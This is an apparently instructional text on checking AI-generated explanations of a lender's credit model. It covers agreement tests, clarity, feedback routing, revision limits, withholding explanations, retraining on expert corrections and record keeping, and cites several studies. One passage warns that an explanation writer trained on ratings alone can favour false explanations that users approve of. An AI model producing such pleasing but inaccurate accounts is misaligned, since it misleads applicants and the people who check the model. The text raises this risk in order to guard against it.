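When an explanation accurately reports an unsound reason, the lender should not replace it with a more acceptable explanation. The applicant is entitled to the real reason for the decision, and Explanation B is the developers' best evidence of what is wrong with the model. Until they fix the model, a member of staff should review applications it refuses for that reason.

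### A batch of 200 explanations

Suppose the lender tests 200 explanations with applicants and against the model, with these results:

| | Agrees with the model | Does not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95 | 55 |
| Unclear | 25 | 25 |

If applicants accept every clear explanation and the lender releases every explanation they accept, it will release 150, of which 55 (37 per cent) misdescribe the model.

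Credit analysts then review the 95 that are clear and in agreement, and find that 15 give unsound reasons. Those 15 explanations are correct, so the fault is in the model. The lender can release 80 explanations, use 15 to repair the model, reword 25 and regenerate 80. The analysts still have to review the 25 reworded explanations. If unsound reasons are as common among them as among the 95, about four will also point to a fault in the model.

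An expert veto without any reruns could make the released batch slightly worse. Suppose 55 of the 150 clear explanations (37 per cent) are false. The analysts read all 150, reject the 15 true ones that give unsound reasons, and accept 50 of the false ones because they sound sensible, rejecting the other 5. The lender would then release 130 explanations, of which 50 (38 per cent) would be false.

The agreement tests should also come before any rewording. Applicants find 50 of the explanations unclear, and half of those are false. If the lender made all 50 clear and released the whole batch, 80 of the 200 explanations (40 per cent) would still misdescribe the model.

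### Where each kind of feedback goes

Applicants and analysts rarely say which quality they are complaining about, so someone has to sort their comments.

| Comment | Who deals with it | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know what this means" | The writer of the explanations | The wording |
| "That isn't what I asked" | The writer of the explanations | The type of explanation |
| "I never missed a payment" | Staff who can correct her record | The record, and then perhaps the decision |
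| "You refused my neighbour, who has a clean record" | The tester | The explanation, if a rerun shows that it is false |
| "An address is a poor reason" | Credit analysts and developers | The model, if the explanation agrees with it |

Unlike a general rating, the comment about the neighbour gives the tester another of the model's decisions to check. The lender can use ratings to compare two versions that have both passed the agreement test. It should not train the explanation writer on ratings alone, because this can favour false explanations that users approve of.

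### Rewording without changing the claim

A complaint about clarity is a reason to change an explanation's wording but not its claims, and it is easy to change the claims by accident. Explanation D tells the applicant that she would need an income of 60,000 with her present record, or 45,000 once the missed payment is no longer on her record. If she finds this confusing, a writer might shorten it to "You would need an income of 45,000." The shorter version is clearer, but it could lead her to reapply too early. With the missed payment still on her record, an income of 45,000 gives her 9 − 3 − 4 = 2 points, and she would be refused. The lender therefore has to repeat the agreement test after every rewording.

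In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) automated this process for models that consist of a mathematical formula. A language model, Llama 3, first describes the formula at the simplest of five levels of detail, a sentence about the overall trend. A second copy of Llama 3 turns the description back into a formula, and software compares the two formulas on 200 inputs. If the largest difference is too big, the first copy writes a more detailed description, up to a full account of every term.

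In 250 runs, 84 per cent of the descriptions eventually passed, and 57 per cent passed at one of the two simplest levels. The other 16 per cent failed even with full detail. The second copy may have caused some of these failures, because in four of the five datasets, repeated attempts to explain the same formula varied more than attempts to explain different formulas. The test was also too lenient in letting the second copy retry a wrong formula after being given the size of its error, which a human reader could not do. Nobody tested whether people found the simpler descriptions clearer.

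The study also shows why agreement cannot replace an expert's judgement. On one dataset, 90 per cent of the runs produced a description that passed. The descriptions were accurate, but they described poor models, whose formulas explained only 12 to 30 per cent of the variation in the data.

### When to stop regenerating

An explanation that fails the agreement test needs new claims, which should come from the test results. Asking a language model to improve its draft without new evidence may not help. Kim and colleagues saw no improvement when their agent reconsidered its drafts without running tests.

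Repeated revision can also make an explanation worse. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 turn SHAP attributions for a model of rice yields into advice for farmers, and then revise the advice ten times. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions without seeing them in order. The average score rose by about a third to a peak at the third or fourth revision, then fell below the original version's score.

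The advice became less concise from the start. Its score for considering costs rose, but the data contained no costs, so the language model had no evidence for what it wrote about them. None of the scientists' seven criteria measured agreement with the yield model, so their scores cannot show which version described the model best. The best number of revisions will differ for other tasks. The lender should set a limit in advance, perhaps three attempts, and keep every version in case an earlier one was better.

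### Withholding an explanation

If no version passes within the limit, the lender should not release the one that came closest. Because refused applicants have a legal right to reasons in both the EU and the United States, withholding the explanation means having a person make the decision. The lender could write:

> Our software could not produce an explanation that passed our checks. A member of staff will decide your application and send you the reasons.

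*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents REX, a system that learns from people's ratings of past explanations and from computed measures of how faithful and stable those explanations are. If REX predicts that an explanation is poor, it withholds both the explanation and the model's output, and leaves the decision to a person.

The researchers tested REX on a football model that estimates the chance of a shot becoming a goal. They had 1,050 explanations each rated by five people who knew the sport, and dropped those on which the raters disagreed too much. REX ranked good explanations above poor ones with an AUROC of 0.64 (chance is 0.5), so it would often have chosen the wrong explanations to withhold. The football model's own confidence scored 0.46, so it was no help in making that choice.

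In this test, a good explanation was one that people agreed with. In tests on other data, a good explanation had to be faithful, stable and plausible, and the researchers partly defined plausibility by which features a model ought to use. Under that standard, REX should withhold Explanation A because it is unfaithful and Explanation B because it gives a poor reason. In both cases a person would decide the application, which protects the applicant. But only Explanation B reveals a fault in the lender's model, so the lender must record which test each withheld explanation failed.

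### Training a model on expert corrections

Once an explanation has passed the agreement test, an expert's objection to its reasons can help developers repair the model. If the lender's formula is the whole model, they can delete the region penalty. A neural network has no single term to delete, so they have to retrain it.

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, showed how to do this with a network that detects a leaf disease in sugar beet. It classified images taken at many wavelengths with 99 per cent accuracy. Heatmaps showed that it recognised diseased samples mainly by the nutrient gel around the leaf, which differed between healthy and diseased samples. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, and the researchers marked it as off limits in every image. They then retrained the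 network to minimise

loss = errors in the answers + λ × (sensitivity of the answers to the marked regions)²

along with a standard penalty on large weights. Sensitivity is how much the answers would shift if the network's features for those regions changed slightly, and λ sets how heavily that counts. The network can reduce its loss only by finding evidence elsewhere, and after retraining it used the leaf, including the disease spots.

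The retrained network's accuracy on the original kind of image fell from 99 to 95 per cent. But when the researchers replaced the background with a uniform average of the whole image, the original network scored 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the retrained one scored 82 per cent. When they used an average of the background alone, the original scored 81 per cent and the retrained one 87 per cent. A developer who looked only at the original test images would have concluded that the correction had made the network worse.

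The method does not always work. A similar network that used ordinary colour photographs still relied partly on the background, whatever settings the researchers tried.

Another way to retrain a model is to add counterexamples, which are copies of the training data that randomly change the feature the model wrongly relies on and keep the correct answer. The lender could copy past applications, change the addresses at random and keep the repayment results, so that addresses in the copies don't help predict repayment. This works with any type of model. Schramowski and colleagues tried it on pictures of clothing with a misleading patch in one corner. One counterexample per picture raised accuracy on new pictures from 48 to 82 per cent, and three raised it to 85 per cent, the same as the penalty method.

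Correcting a model usually lowers its accuracy on familiar data. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tried both methods and a combination of them on a network that labels people in photographs as male or female. They wanted the network to base its labels on the person and not the background. Of 22 corrected versions, 20 were less accurate than the original, which scored 74.6 per cent. The version whose heatmaps best matched the person scored 66.1 per cent, but another version improved the match almost as much without losing accuracy.

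A correction removes only the wrong reasons that someone has marked. That study used outlines of the people in the photographs in place of human feedback. The outlines included clothing, so the corrections gave the network no information about whether it should rely on stereotyped clothes.

Real people may give good enough corrections, at least on easy tasks. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, asked 713 people to check whether a box on a blurred photograph enclosed a face, and to move it if not. Their corrections were generally accurate, and it made little difference whether they saw most of the wrong boxes early or late. The task needed no expertise, and because the classifier was fictitious, the study did not test whether the corrections would improve a model. For harder images, *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation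 via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025) reports that experts consistently made better corrections than non-experts, though relying on experts makes it hard to correct very large datasets.

A model may also improve just because it has more training data. To rule this out, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) included a "random teacher" that accepted or discarded new training images at random. The lender could retrain one copy of its model on the analysts' corrections and another on random ones.

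Schramowski and colleagues point out that all such training assumes that both the explanation and the user's feedback are faithful. If an analyst objects to a reason in a false explanation, the developers may train the model to ignore something it never used. The analyst can also be wrong about lending, so before removing the region penalty, the lender should compare repayment with and without it among similar borrowers. The lender may still decide that fairness justifies removing a penalty that predicts repayment, but it should record that as a policy decision, not as the correction of an error.

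### Testing a correction before accepting it

*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes FD-SCoPE, a clinical system that tests an expert's corrections before reusing them. The system answers questions about a table of 159 records of cancer drug trials. When a question needs a fact that the table does not contain, such as which protein a drug targets, FD-SCoPE selects the relevant trials with a database query and works out the missing fact, preferably with a short program that the user can inspect.

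When an expert corrects some of the answers, the system handles the corrections as follows:

1. It groups the corrected values by the kind of fact they concern.
2. If there are at least six different values, it sets 30 per cent aside.
3. A language model writes a program that reproduces the rest.
4. The system accepts the program only if it matches at least 90 per cent of the values the language model saw and at least 90 per cent of those set aside. The language model gets up to four attempts.

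Some facts, such as a drug's brand name, have to be looked up one by one, so a program cannot work them out for unseen cases. For these facts, the system fits the program to all the corrections and requires 95 per cent agreement.

In the main experiment, the system received corrections for 299 questions and then answered 1,201 others. Its score for derived facts (F1, which penalises both missing and wrong values) rose from 77.9 to 84.9 per cent. To check that it had not just memorised answers, the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials. On the other half, the share of correct values rose from 84.1 to 90.5 per cent.

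No clinician used the system in the study. The researchers took the corrections from reference answers, which are more consistent than a busy doctor's corrections would be. So the experiment shows that the system can learn from good corrections, but not how much time experts would need or how their mistakes would affect it. The values set aside for checking come from the same expert, so if she consistently misunderstood a drug class, a program that repeated her error would still pass.

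One accepted program also led the system to apply a rule it had learned for one kind of fact to 17 questions about a related kind, drugs that block the growth of blood vessels. The system's score on those questions fell from 100 to 5.9 per cent. The test had shown that the rule worked where the expert had made corrections, but had not shown where the rule should stop applying. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule, although in their experiment the software approved every program that passed the test.

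The lender could use a similar test with an extra step. Suppose its analysts would reverse 40 of the model's decisions, and a developer writes a new rule based on 28 of them. The lender could require the rule to match the analysts' answer in at least 11 of the other 12. It should also run the rule on decisions the analysts did not want to change, and have an analyst review any it reverses.

### Checking again after an update

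Repairing the model can change which explanations are true. Suppose the lender removes the region penalty and changes nothing else. The table shows the effect on people in region R who earn 40,000.

| Missed payments | Old model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, refusal | 8, approval |
| 1 | 1, refusal | 5, approval |
| 2 | −2, refusal | 2, refusal |

The original applicant, who has missed one payment, now gets her loan, so Explanation D no longer describes what she needs. Someone with two missed payments is still refused, but under the repaired model it is true to tell him that his missed payments are the reason. That would have been false under the old model, which would have refused him even with a clean record.

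After any change to the model, the lender should therefore rerun the agreement tests, including those for explanations that passed before. Testing 200 explanations with eight cases each takes 1,600 runs, which would be almost instant with the lender's formula. A language model that needed 30 runs per case would bring the total to 48,000, so the lender might test a random sample first. The clarity results still hold as long as the wording and the readers stay the same. Analysts need to judge soundness again only where the new explanations give different reasons.

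A lender should test both clarity and agreement when it replaces the explanation writer or gives it a new prompt, even if the lending model has not changed. If the lender rents a model from another company, it should also repeat a fixed set of tests regularly, in case that company changes the model without notice.

### What to record

The lender can repeat its tests only if it has kept them. This is what it might record for the shortened version of Explanation D:

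| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Lending model 3, explanation writer 2 |
| Application | Income 40,000, one missed payment, region R |
| Applicant's question | What would get this application approved? |
| Explanation | "You would need an income of 45,000." |
| Test | Income raised to 45,000, nothing else changed |
| Result | The explanation implies approval; the model refused |
| Clarity | The applicant restated it correctly |
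| Soundness | Not judged, because the agreement test failed |
| Action | Regenerated, first of three permitted attempts |

The record should also show who chose the action and when. If experts reviewed the explanation, the record should include the answer each expert gave before they discussed the case. For a language model, it needs the full prompt, the settings and the result of every run.

FD-SCoPE keeps a similar record for every question, with the query, the examples it used, the results and the method for working out each missing fact. After the failure on the 17 drug questions, a developer could search these records for every answer that used the faulty program. The lender could do the same if it found a mistake in one of its tests, and send corrected explanations to the affected applicants.
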